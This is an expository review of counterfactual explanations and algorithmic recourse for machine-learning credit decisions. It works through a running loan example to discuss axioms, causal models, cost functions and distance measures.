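The complaint is correct about the applicant's life, but Wachter and colleagues claimed only to describe the model. Guidotti distinguishes the causal relation between input and decision, which a counterfactual captures, from causal relations among the features, which it may violate. Freiesleben gives the example of an applicant who works for years to earn the higher salary she was told about, only for the bank to refuse her because she is five years older.

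Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, offer principles for stating the unspoken assumptions behind such uses, whichever theory of counterfactuals one prefers. These principles would be useful for the law-school network from the 2017 paper. Changing a student's race from black to white while keeping the exam score shows how the network treats that entry, but not what score the student would have had in a society that treated her differently. An explanation that mentions race can easily suggest that it shows this too.

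Even with a full causal model, "if your debt had been 11" can mean more than one thing. Pearl's method intervenes by setting the debt to 11, overriding whatever normally produces it, and keeps the background conditions as they were. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops an alternative that keeps the causal laws intact and traces the changed debt to different background conditions. The paper cites ample evidence that people reason this way.

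The two readings can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose debt always equals 35 minus half of income, which fits the applicant's debt of 15 and income of 40. If somebody pays off 4 of her debt, her score is 40 − 22 + 15 = 33 and the bank still refuses her. On a backtracking reading, she could have had a debt of 11 only by earning 48, so her score is 48 − 22 + 15 = 41 and the bank approves her.

An explanation that uses backtracking can still belong to Lewis's tradition. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that Lewis-style models allow backtracking, and gives an example in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock shatters it. If the bottle would still have broken without the second throw, that throw was not a cause. But if the closest world without the second throw is one in which neither person throws, the bottle survives in that world, and the second throw counts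 as a cause.

So the name is defensible, but the applicant may understand a different kind of counterfactual from the one the bank computes. The wording "With a debt of 10, and everything else on your form unchanged" would be clumsier but harder to misread.

### Nine axioms and five types

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties one might want from a method and work out which ones a method can satisfy together, rather than proposing another definition. They assume that each feature has a limited number of possible values. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values, and a method as a rule that returns a set of explanations for each case.

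| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values that the case has |
| Coreness | The explanation contains only values shared by every case with that decision |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing exactly these values changes the decision, whatever the new values are |
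| Novelty | The explanation contains no value that the case has |
| Strong Validity | No case with these values gets the original decision |
| Weak Validity | Putting these values into the case changes the decision |

("Feasibility" has other meanings elsewhere in the literature.)

Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and her favourite activity:

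| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible. Two of them fail by logic alone:

- **Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty.** A non-empty explanation can't consist of values that the case has and also contain none of them.
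- **Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity.** Putting a case's own values back into it changes nothing.

The friend who likes reading on a freezing day, and so goes to the cinema, shows why three more fail:

- **Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness.** The cinema cases have no value in common, so there is nothing to build an explanation from.
- **Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility.** One explanation would have to be part of every cinema case, which is impossible for the same reason.
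- **Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity.** Replacing "freezing" with "mild" still gives the cinema. So does replacing "reading" with "climbing", or replacing both values with "mild" and "skiing".

A lamp with two switches, which is off whenever the switches match, rules out the other two. Suppose that both switches are down.

- **Success, Novelty and Strong Validity.** Putting one switch up turns the lamp on, but "up" guarantees nothing, since the lamp is off when both are up.
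- **Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty.** One explanation would have to suit both "off" cases, and every switch position already occurs in one of them.

The Success axiom is in all seven sets. A method that never returned an explanation would satisfy the other eight axioms, because it would have no explanations that could violate them. The theorem therefore concerns which of those axioms a method must give up if it has to return an explanation for everyone.

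The axioms that can hold together produce five types of counterfactual. Necessary reasons are values that the case has and whose removal changes the decision. Sufficient reasons are values whose presence changes it. Each kind can be global, applying to a whole class, or local, applying to one case. Local sufficient reasons come in a sceptical version, which guarantees a different decision whatever the other features are, and a credulous version, which needs the rest of the case to stay as it is. The table gives the reasons that consist of a single value:

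| Type | Defining axioms | Mild, climbing (mountain) | Freezing, reading (cinema) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | none | none |
| Local necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | mild; climbing | none |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | hot; reading | hot |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | hot; reading | hot |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | hot; freezing; reading; skiing | hot; skiing |

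The beach has a global necessary reason, "hot", because every beach case has that value and no other case does. The two rows for global and sceptical sufficient reasons match here, but they differ when the reasons are longer. "Mild and reading" is a global reason against the mountain, but not a sceptical reason for the mild-day climber, who already has "mild".

For the friend who likes reading on a freezing day, "skiing" is a credulous reason because a skier would go to the mountain in that weather. It isn't a sceptical reason, because on a mild day the skier goes to the cinema too.

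Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons, including methods that minimise a distance and methods that change as few features as possible. Each in effect ranks the changes that would work and returns the top-ranked ones, so the methods differ only in the ranking. For the freezing-day reader, a method that changes the fewest features would have to return both "hot" and "skiing", although Amgoud and Cooper list only "hot". The choice between "any input" and "the nearest input" is also a choice within this type, between taking every credulous reason and taking only the best-ranked.

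The field had good grounds for settling on credulous reasons. One always exists as long as the model gives at least two different decisions, and checking it takes a single run of the model. For features with yes-or-no values, checking a global reason or a sceptical sufficient reason belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general solution. But a credulous reason depends on everything else staying the same. If the refused applicant cuts her debt to 10 but her income meanwhile falls to 38, her score is 33 and the bank refuses her again.

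Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because they are short and don't need to list every alternative value. But they would rarely exist for a loan, because a necessary reason has to work whatever the new value is, and the new debt could be larger. If the applicant's income, debt and age could all get worse as well as better, she has no necessary reason of either kind.

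## Recourse and how it differs from a counterfactual explanation

When people act on an explanation, everything else rarely stays the same. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant, who is 30 and has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, that an income of 50 would have got her the loan. If she finds a better-paid job and uses some of the extra money to pay off debt, a smaller raise would be enough. If she has to borrow for a car to get to the new job, even a raise of 10 may be too little. Researchers who study recourse look at what she can do to get the loan. They disagree about how much this differs from explaining why she was refused.

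### Three definitions of recourse

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability "to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model" by changing features they can act on, such as income but not age. Whether someone has recourse in this sense depends on the person and the model, so they can have it without anyone telling them that they do.

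Two people with the same score can differ in whether they have recourse. A second applicant with an income of 10, no debt and an age of 30 also scores 25, but she can't raise her score by paying off debt. If her income is a fixed benefit, she can only wait twenty years, so she has no recourse.

To find such cases, Ustun and colleagues wrote a program for linear scores that either returns the easiest change a person can make or proves that none exists. The proof matters because a search can fail even when a change exists. They fault the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues for offering no such proof and for allowing changes that nobody can make. They also say it considers only changes that lead to a case in the training data. That claim looks mistaken, since the 2017 search proposed values such as 0.3 for a student's race.

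*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) defines recourse as an "actionable set of changes a person can undertake" to improve her outcome. The formal version looks for the closest approved profile among those that are reasonably likely given the data, then lists which features differ and by how much. Apart from the likelihood condition, this is a counterfactual explanation in the form of a list.

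The results of Joshi and colleagues show that such a list can be hard to act on. For one credit-card client who a classifier predicted would default, the method of Ustun and colleagues recommended a latest payment of 6,010 instead of 80, along with a change in marital status. Joshi and colleagues considered such a large payment unrealistic. With a neural network as the classifier, their own method recommended a highest bill of 1,549 over the last six months and a latest bill of 2,060. They point out that no client can achieve this, because the highest bill can't be lower than the latest one.

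The third definition comes from philosophy. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2020), call recourse a "systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions" made by algorithms or bureaucracies across many possible situations. They argue that it is a "modally robust" good, meaning one that brings its benefits in many possible situations, not only in the actual one. In their view, it supports trust and a person's ability to make and carry out long-term plans.

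This standard seems stricter than the other two. Suppose the applicant could get the loan by paying off 5 of her debt, but an unexpected medical bill would leave her with no way to get it. She has recourse according to Ustun and colleagues, but by this standard her recourse is fragile. A process for reversing bureaucratic decisions would presumably also include correcting a wrong entry in her file, which doesn't change her circumstances.

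A paper on how to "provide recourse" may be about building models that leave people a way to get a favorable decision, or about listing changes for each person to make.

### A profile or a set of actions

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* quotes all three definitions and tries to unite them. It proposes that a person has recourse if she can understand an unfavourable decision and act on that understanding. She therefore needs to know what profile would have got the loan and what actions would have led her to develop that profile. The survey calls the first a contrastive explanation and the second a consequential recommendation.

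The bank can answer the first question by running its model on altered inputs. To answer the second, it also needs to know how the applicant's features affect one another outside the model. According to the survey, anyone who wants to provide recourse should primarily aim to give recommendations, but most of the methods in its table produce only explanations because explanations require fewer assumptions.

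Verma and colleagues write that the difference between counterfactual explanations and recourse "has blurred", because newer counterfactual methods also take into account which changes a person can make. This answers the complaint Ustun and colleagues made about the 2017 method, but not the survey's point, because a rule that age can't be altered doesn't specify what happens to the applicant's debt when her income rises.

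However, Verma and colleagues also list causality as a separate requirement, asking that counterfactuals respect any known causal relations. For example, a new degree takes time, so a counterfactual that adds a degree but leaves the person's age unchanged describes something that can't happen. This requirement brings counterfactual explanations closer to recourse, but the two can still lead to different advice.

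### Structural causal models

Judea Pearl's structural causal model is the usual tool for working out the effects of an action. Some of the variables in its equations appear in the data. The rest, called background variables, stand for everything that isn't in the data. The causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

Suppose that each extra 1 of income lowers the applicant's debt by 0.25, a weaker link than in the earlier example of backtracking. The equation for debt is then

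debt = u − 0.25 × income

where u covers everything else that affects her debt, such as her rent and her spending habits. Income and age depend only on background variables of their own.

In this framework, an action is an intervention. It replaces the equation for one variable with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. Pearl's procedure for computing the result has three steps, shown here for a raise of 10:

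1. **Abduction.** Work out the background values from what is known about her. Her debt of 15 equals u − 10, so u is 25.
2. **Action.** Set her income to 50.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything that depends on income. Her debt becomes 25 − 12.5 = 12.5.

Her new score is 50 − 25 + 15 = 40, five points more than she needs. The resulting profile is called a structural counterfactual.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give a shortcut for models in which the background variable is added on. The new value of a feature that the person doesn't act on is its old value plus the difference made by changes in its causes. Effects run only in the direction of the arrows, so paying off debt doesn't change the applicant's income in this model, where debt has no effect on income.

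### The nearest applicant and the cheapest action

The two questions in the survey correspond to two optimisation problems. The first looks for an explanation:

arg min over x′ of d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve

This is the simpler statement of the 2017 objective. The second problem looks for a recommendation:

arg min over a in A(x) of cost(a; x), subject to f(x′(a)) = approve

Here the search is over actions instead of altered versions of the applicant. A(x) is the set of actions available to the applicant, cost(a; x) is the effort that action a requires of her, and x′(a) is the structural counterfactual that results from a.

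If only her income changes and the features are independent, she needs a raise of 10. With the causal link, a raise of a adds a to her score directly and another 0.5a through the fall in her debt. She needs 1.5a = 10, so a raise of 6.67 is enough:

| | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Raise of 6.67, debt held at 15 | 46.67 | 15 | 31.67 |
| Raise of 6.67, debt allowed to fall | 46.67 | 13.33 | 35 |

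The solutions to the two problems can also change different features. Suppose a change of one thousand dollars in debt counts 1.5 times as much as the same change in income, both as distance and as effort. The nearest approved applicant is then the one with a debt of 10, at a distance of 7.5, because changing income alone gives a distance of 10. But the raise of 6.67 takes an effort of only 6.67, while paying off 5 of debt takes 7.5, so the action that requires the least effort is to earn more.

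The applicant would then end up with an income of 46.67 and a debt of 13.33, which is 9.17 away from where she started. This is further than the nearest counterfactual, but it takes her less effort to reach. Distance counts every difference between the two profiles, whereas cost counts only what she does herself, and her debt falls as a result of the raise. Requiring counterfactuals to respect causal relations therefore doesn't ensure that the nearest one takes the least effort, because the profile with the higher income respects them and is still further away.

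The causal model doesn't always change the advice. If $1,000 of debt counts the same as $1,000 of income, the counterfactual and recourse problems have the same solution, which is to pay off $5,000 of debt.

Karimi and colleagues give a similar example. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 would get a loan with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also lifts the balance to $28,000, which is enough to get the loan. They calculate that this takes about half the effort of adding $5,000 to the balance directly. This result depends on their measure of effort, which divides each change by that feature's range in the data. In dollars, the $10,000 raise is twice as large as the $5,000 added to the balance.

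They also tried the approach on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. The action that took the least effort was to wait one year and ask for $800 less credit, which they rated as 42% less effort. Across 50 people whom the models had classed as risky, the older approach took on average 39% more effort with one classifier and 65% more with another. These figures show how much the two problems can differ, but they don't show that real borrowers would be spared that much effort. The causal equations were straight lines fitted to the same kind of data, and nobody checked whether waiting a year or borrowing less has the predicted effects.

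Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. Suppose the applicant needs a car for the better job, so that each extra 1 of income raises her debt by 0.25. After a raise of 10, she has a debt of 17.5 and a score of 30, so the bank refuses her again. She would need a raise of 20. If each extra 1 of income raised her debt by 0.5, no raise would help. Karimi and colleagues prove that following a counterfactual as a plan of action is guaranteed to work only if the features the person acts on have no effects on other features.

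Even with the right equations, the result depends on how she acts. With the original link, suppose she gets a raise of 4 and also uses a gift to pay off 2 of her debt. If the raise still lowers her debt by 1, her debt falls by 3 in total to 12, and she scores exactly 35. A standard intervention would instead fix her debt at 13 and cut its link to income, which gives a score of only 33. Karimi and colleagues therefore allow additive interventions, which keep the existing link. They note that some actions fit neither form, since a new job may change both a person's income and her length of employment.

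### Whether anyone can guarantee recourse

The bank rarely knows equations like these. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if an action affects other features, the bank cannot in general guarantee its result without knowing the true equations, however much data it has. The proof uses two causal models that give the same predictions for all observations and experiments but different predictions of what would happen to a particular individual.

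A version with the loan applicant shows how this is possible. Suppose that debt in people's old jobs equals a hidden number u, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. Debt in a new job is also u in one possible world, and 20 − u in the other. Either way, debts in the new job are spread evenly between 0 and 20, so even an experiment that randomly assigned people to jobs would give the same results in both worlds. But the applicant has a debt of 15, so her u is 15. If the new job pays 45, she ends up with a debt of 15 and a score of 30 in the first world, where the advice fails, and with a debt of 5 and a score of 50 in the second, where it works easily.

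Karimi and colleagues say that telling such worlds apart requires counterfactual data, which nobody can ever have. That may be slightly too strong for recourse, where the action is still to come. A researcher who followed the same people from old job to new would see the difference between these two worlds, provided that u stayed the same for each person in the meantime, which is another assumption and hard to check.

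The theorem also has an exception for actions that affect no other features, which can guarantee recourse without full knowledge of the causal relations. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* leaves this out when it summarises the theorem as saying that recourse can't be guaranteed without a full specification of those relations. If debt affects neither income nor age, paying off 5 of it will get the applicant the loan whatever the other equations are, as long as the bank keeps its model. She needs to know that debt has no such effects, but she doesn't need to know every equation.

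Karimi and colleagues add that even the true equations can't always predict a person's result exactly, because what is known about her sometimes fits several background values.

They respond by aiming for a high probability of success. Suppose the bank knows only that each increase of 1 in income lowers debt by some amount between 0 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. A raise of 6.67 then succeeds half the time, a raise of 9.09 succeeds nine times out of ten, and only a raise of 10 is certain to work.

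Karimi and colleagues propose two methods for estimating such probabilities from data. The first assumes that background influences are additive and follow a bell curve, and it averages over many possible equations instead of picking the best one. The second assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant in the features that the action can't affect. For a raise, this means ignoring her present debt, because the raise may change it. The second method tends to recommend larger changes because the action has to work for a group of people, not only for her.

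They tested both on simulated loan applicants, for whom they knew the true equations:

| Method, with a logistic regression as the classifier | Recommendations that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single best guess, straight-line equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| Single best guess, curved equations | 41% | 15.6 |
| Averaging over equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

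The 19% is the worst result in the experiments. With a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the straight-line guess worked 94% of the time. A wrong causal model does the most harm when the recommended action barely takes the person across the boundary, because any error can leave her on the wrong side. The more cautious methods avoid this by recommending slightly more change than seems necessary.

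The choice between the two methods depends partly on what the background variables represent. If u reflects the applicant's lasting habits, it makes sense to work out her own value and keep it fixed. If u also reflects interest rates or the job market, it may change before she reapplies, so the average over similar people is probably better.

Both methods still need the complete causal graph. Chou and colleagues describe the approach as working with a partial causal model, but only the knowledge of the equations is partial. Both methods also assume that there are no hidden common causes. If careful people tend both to earn more and to borrow less, income and debt will be related in the data even if a raise does not reduce debt. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of causal methods, calls this assumption unrealistic in some situations.

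When only part of the graph is known, Karimi and colleagues suggest recommending only actions whose effects can still be worked out, or calculating limits on the effects, but they leave both ideas to future work. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a later approach that sets limits on the expected effect of an action. If the link between income and debt is between 0 and 0.5, the applicant needs a raise of between 5 and 10. If the link might also run the other way, as it did with the car, the upper figure could be 20 or more, and the advice would be of little use to her.

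### Getting approved or becoming able to repay

So far, an action has counted as successful if it changes the bank's decision. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguish this from another idea of recourse, which they trace to König and co-authors (2023). On that view, the person's actions should change the outcome the model is meant to predict. For a loan, this means she should become more likely to repay.

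An action can change a model's decision without making the applicant better able to repay, because a model usually relies on signs of repayment as well as causes of it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera give borrowing from family to raise a bank balance as an example of a possible action. That may well change the bank's decision, but the applicant would owe her family as much as she added to her balance. Similarly, if she moved 5 of her debt from a bank to her parents, her recorded debt would fall to 10 and the bank would approve her, although she would be no better able to repay.

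Such advice is bad for the bank, and may be bad for her too if she takes on a loan she can't afford. It is also unlikely to work for long, because if many people followed it, low recorded debt would stop predicting repayment and the bank would have a reason to retrain its model. Actions that really improve a person's finances should be more likely to keep working after retraining.

But a requirement to improve can be unfair to someone the model has misjudged. If the applicant would have repaid anyway, the bank made the mistake, and she doesn't need to fix anything in her finances. The requirement also takes more causal knowledge, since the bank would have to know what makes people repay as well as how their features affect one another. The bank sees repayment only among people it has lent to, so it knows least about the people who need the advice.

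It seems reasonable to prefer actions that achieve both when available. If there are none, the applicant and the bank may want different things from the same recommendation.

### Whose interests recourse serves

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object to treating recourse as the main aim of explanations. In ordinary English, recourse includes disputing a decision or taking legal action, but in this literature it means changing oneself to meet the model's criteria. They think the word makes such advice sound morally better than it is.

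They imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses mainly because of age. One counterfactual is that the bank would have approved the applicant if they had been five to ten years younger. Another is that it would have approved them with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The applicant can act only on the second, so a recourse method would choose it and leave out the main reason for the refusal. The applicant would then think that the problem was the debt and would not learn that the bank had relied on age, which might be grounds for a complaint.

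The same thing happens in the loan model. A method that treats age as fixed never shows the applicant whether a different age would change the decision, which is what she needs to know if she suspects the bank of penalizing her for being young.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also use the analogy of a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the builder broke safety rules. It might be true that the fire wouldn't have spread if the tenants had kept no furniture along the walls and installed fountains instead. The tenants could even do this in their next home, but offering this as the explanation would shift the blame from the landlord to them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that the example is silly, but it shows that a counterfactual can be true and actionable and still be evasive. The analogy is weaker where the institution has done nothing wrong, for example if the applicant really would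 struggle to repay.

Some of their other criticisms concern the assumptions recourse methods make. A method may assume that a person can pay off a large debt quickly. It may assign a degree the same cost for everyone, although a degree is much harder to get for someone with little money or free time. Advice to cut "non-essential" spending also involves a judgement about what is essential, and some people would include donations to their church. Better cost functions could solve some of these problems, but the bank would need to know a great deal about each applicant's life.

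Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also describe a danger they call "explanation hacking". A complicated model may have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, so someone has to choose among them. The bank can search until it finds one that suits it, much as a scientist can p-hack by trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. It can also tell a regulator one thing and the applicant another. They accept that this is possible with every kind of counterfactual explanation, but think recourse makes it worse because judgements about what is feasible give the bank more excuses for leaving something out.

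*A survey of algorithmic recourse* raises the same concern and suggests random audits, or a rule that banks must offer a minimum number of different options. However, offering more options reveals more about the model. If the bank gives an applicant the nearest counterfactual, she learns that everyone whose profile is closer to hers than that counterfactual would get the same decision she did. With enough such answers, an outsider could reconstruct the model or work out whether the bank had refused a friend with a similar profile.

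Sullivan and Kasirzadeh prefer explanations that give the main reasons for a decision, even if these involve impossible changes such as becoming younger. They offer principles for such explanations but leave the methods to others. Judging by the loan model, the main reason won't be easy to find. Debt has the largest weight in the formula, but a thousand dollars of debt isn't directly comparable to a year of age. The applicant's age accounts for the whole refusal if she is compared with an approved 50-year-old who has the same income and debt, but her debt does if she is compared with an approved applicant of her own age who has a debt of 10. Someone still has to choose the comparison, which gives the bank much of the same freedom.

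Others keep recourse as a goal but doubt that it belongs with explanations. In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue that recourse is a recommendation problem and should have its own ethical standards, which they draw from the capability approach, a theory that focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. Under these standards, an action that is technically open to an applicant counts for little if her circumstances put it out of reach. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) question the link on practical grounds. Their title, *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, suggests that even people who only want to reverse a decision might do better with something other than a counterfactual.

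A bank can give a refused applicant both reasons and advice. US law already requires lenders to tell people the principal reason for refusing them credit, and Ustun and colleagues proposed adding a list of actionable changes to that notice. The applicant would then learn both that her age had counted against her and that paying off 5 of her debt would get her the loan. The objection about hidden reasons applies mainly to a bank that sends her only the list.

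## Closeness, sparsity and diversity

The reviews mostly agree that when a bank tells a refused applicant what to change, the changes should be small and few. They also mostly agree that if the bank offers several options, these should differ from one another. Each of these requirements depends on a measure of how different two applicants are, and different measures lead to different advice.

### How the distance decides the answer

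The simplest measure, the L1 norm, adds up the changes in all the features. It is also called Manhattan distance, because a walk through a grid of streets is measured the same way, by adding up blocks. Every unit adds the same amount to the distance, so the nearest approved applicant differs only in the feature that gives the most points per unit. For the refused applicant, who is ten points short, that feature is debt, which falls by 5.

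The Euclidean, or straight-line, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The first unit of change in a feature adds 1 to that sum, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5, so minimising the distance spreads the change across all the features. This is why the straight-line answer has 1.9 more income, 3.8 less debt and about one more year of age.

Both measures treat a thousand dollars as equal to a year. To put features on a common scale, Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

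d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the typical gap between a person's value and the median. If five past applicants have incomes of 20, 33, 45, 57 and 70, the median is 45, the gaps are 25, 12, 0, 12 and 25, and the MAD, the median of these gaps, is 12. If the richest applicant earned 300 instead of 70, the MAD would still be 12, but the standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would rise from about 18 to about 105.

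Suppose the MADs are 12 for income, 4 for debt and 8 for age. The order of the three single changes is then different:

| Change | Manhattan distance | Weighted by MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Debt down by 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Age up by 20 | 20 | 2.50 |

The bank would now tell her to earn more, although neither she nor the model has changed. Dividing by the MADs before applying the Euclidean formula gives a fourth answer, in which her income is 6.4 higher, her debt is 1.4 lower and she is 1.4 years older.

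The choice of distance also changed the counterfactuals for the law-school data in the 2017 paper. The counterfactual that raised a black student's exam score to 33.5 used the MAD-weighted distance and left the student's grade average at 3.3. With an unscaled Euclidean distance, the grade average rose to 5.3 and the exam score hardly changed. Another student's grade average went from 2.7 to 8.4 under the unscaled distance, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so a jump of several grade points adds little to the unscaled distance.

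Scaling gets rid of such absurdities, but it makes the doubtful assumption that a feature is easy for one person to change if it varies widely between people. Incomes have a large MAD because people earn very different amounts, which doesn't mean that any one of them can easily earn more. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a new degree is hard to get, however common degrees are in the data, so they count any change of category as a distance of 1. For numbers they keep the MAD, although the same objection applies.

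The MAD also fails for yes-or-no features. The median of such a feature is its more common value, so the typical gap is zero and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) points this out and uses a rescaled standard deviation for these features instead. Division by zero would also occur for any number that is the same for most people, such as a count of missed payments that is usually zero.

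### Weighted norms and percentiles

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, let the user mix several measures. They divide each numerical change by the feature's range in the data, which gives a list δ of numbers between 0 and 1, and then compute

d(x, x′) = α‖δ‖₀ + β‖δ‖₁ + γ‖δ‖∞

The first term counts the features that change, the second adds up the scaled changes, and the third is the largest single change. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* gives a later version that adds a Euclidean term. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ, subject to (α + β)/J + γ = 1, where J is the number of features. This condition is presumably meant to keep the distance between 0 and 1, but that would require multiplying α + β by J instead of dividing it by J.

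With ranges of 50 for income, 30 for debt and 40 for age, these are the applicants with the smallest largest change for each number of features:

| Approved applicant | Features changed | Sum of scaled changes | Largest scaled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt −5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Income +4.5, debt −2.7 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Income +3.8, debt −2.3, age +3.1 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

If only the largest change matters, the last row is nearest. If the number of changed features gets even a tenth as much weight as the largest change, the first row is nearest, because each extra feature adds 1 to the count and reduces the largest change by only a few hundredths. A user who sets these weights by intuition may determine which row is nearest without realizing it.

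Ranges are also sensitive to extreme values. If one of the past applicants earned 300 instead of 70, the income range would grow from 50 to 280. A raise of 10 would then count as 0.04 instead of 0.20, so the advice would switch from the debt change to the raise.

Ustun and colleagues measure changes by rank instead. If Qₖ(v) is the share of the population whose value for feature k is at most v, their maximum percentile shift is

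cost(a; x) = max over k of |Qₖ(xₖ + aₖ) − Qₖ(xₖ)|

Suppose that raising her income from 40 to 50 moves the applicant from the 40th percentile to the 60th, that cutting her debt from 15 to 10 moves her from the 70th to the 40th, and that percentiles change proportionally in between. If her age is fixed, she can get the loan with the smallest maximum percentile shift by earning 6 more and owing 2 less, which moves her 12 percentiles in each feature. The bank can then say that any action that gets her the loan must move at least one feature by 12 percentiles or more.

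This makes the measure useful for checking a whole model. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit classifier on the full set of 112,500 people and another on about 98,000, leaving out everyone under 35. They adjusted both to approve a tenth of applicants. Leaving young adults out of the training data raised the median shift they needed for approval from 14 percentiles in some feature to 66.

For advice to individuals they propose a second formula, the total log-percentile shift:

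cost(a; x) = sum over k of log[(1 − Qₖ(xₖ + aₖ)) / (1 − Qₖ(xₖ))]

As printed, the logarithmic formula gives increases a negative cost, so each term needs an absolute value. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile then has a cost of 0.11, and moving from the 90th to the 95th has a cost of 0.69. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* uses nearly the same example to show that percentile measures treat moves near the top as harder, but prints the maximum formula beside it, which gives both moves a cost of 0.05. The logarithmic formula suits features that a person wants to raise. It gets debt backwards, giving almost no cost to clearing the last of a small debt and a high cost to a modest cut in an unusually large one. Ranking debts from largest to smallest would fix this.

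None of these formulas captures everything that makes a change hard. A distance is normally the same in both directions, but *A survey of algorithmic recourse* notes that spending $500 is easier than saving it. The survey concludes that technical work alone can't settle what distance and cost should mean.

Researchers often treat closeness as a sign that people will find a counterfactual plausible, but in 2021 Keane and colleagues knew of no user study showing which distance measure, if any, matches what people perceive as close. It is also unclear how close a counterfactual needs to be. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two rooms, but it makes no sense as an explanation. Keane and colleagues nevertheless recommend that researchers keep reporting Manhattan and Euclidean distances so that methods remain comparable. They also suggest reporting the average distance of a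 method's counterfactuals divided by the average distance between real cases with different outcomes.

This criticism seems right, and it applies to percentile shifts too. Distances calculated with the same formula are useful for comparing how small a change each method finds, but they don't show whether the smaller change is easier to make or to understand.

### Three ways to get few changes

Closeness and sparsity are easy to confuse because minimizing the Manhattan distance often produces a counterfactual with both. In the loan example, it puts the entire change into one feature. But a counterfactual can have one property without the other. An income of 90 changes only one feature, as an income of 50 does, but it is farther from the original. The counterfactual that minimizes the Euclidean distance is close but changes more than one feature.

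Closeness and sparsity can conflict even under the MAD-weighted Manhattan distance. Suppose the applicant can't raise her income by more than 6. The nearest approved applicant then has an income higher by 6 and a debt lower by 2, at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Changing only one feature means cutting debt by 5, at a distance of 1.25. Someone has to decide whether changing one feature instead of two is worth the extra distance.

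One approach is to add a penalty that encourages sparsity to the objective. Verma and colleagues write this as g(x′ − x), where g can be the number of changed features or their L1 norm. If each changed feature adds 0.3, the two-feature answer has a total of 1.6 and the debt-only answer 1.55, so the debt-only answer is preferred. With a penalty below 0.25 per feature, the two-feature answer would be. If the distance is already a Manhattan distance, adding an L1 norm with the same weights wouldn't change the order, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor.

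A more direct method is to require that at most s features change, so that the objective can minimise something else. With s = 1, the answer is to cut debt by 5. If the applicant could pay off no more than 4, the only answer would be to wait twenty years.

Gradient-based methods repeatedly adjust the input in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. They have difficulty minimising the number of changed features, because each feature's contribution to the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as it changes and then stays flat, which gives no direction to follow. Mothilal and colleagues therefore leave the count out of the objective for their method, DiCE. Afterwards, they take the numerical features that changed only slightly and restore their original values one at a time, for as long as the decision stays favourable.

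This works well when the search has changed more than it needed to. If it returns 10.2 more income, 0.5 less debt and 0.3 more years of age, the last two changes are unnecessary, and restoring both features still leaves a score of 35.2. But the procedure only undoes changes, so it can't find a solution that requires a larger change to one feature. If the search returns 6 more income and 2 less debt, restoring either feature brings the score below 35, so the procedure stops with two changes, even though a larger cut in debt alone would be enough.

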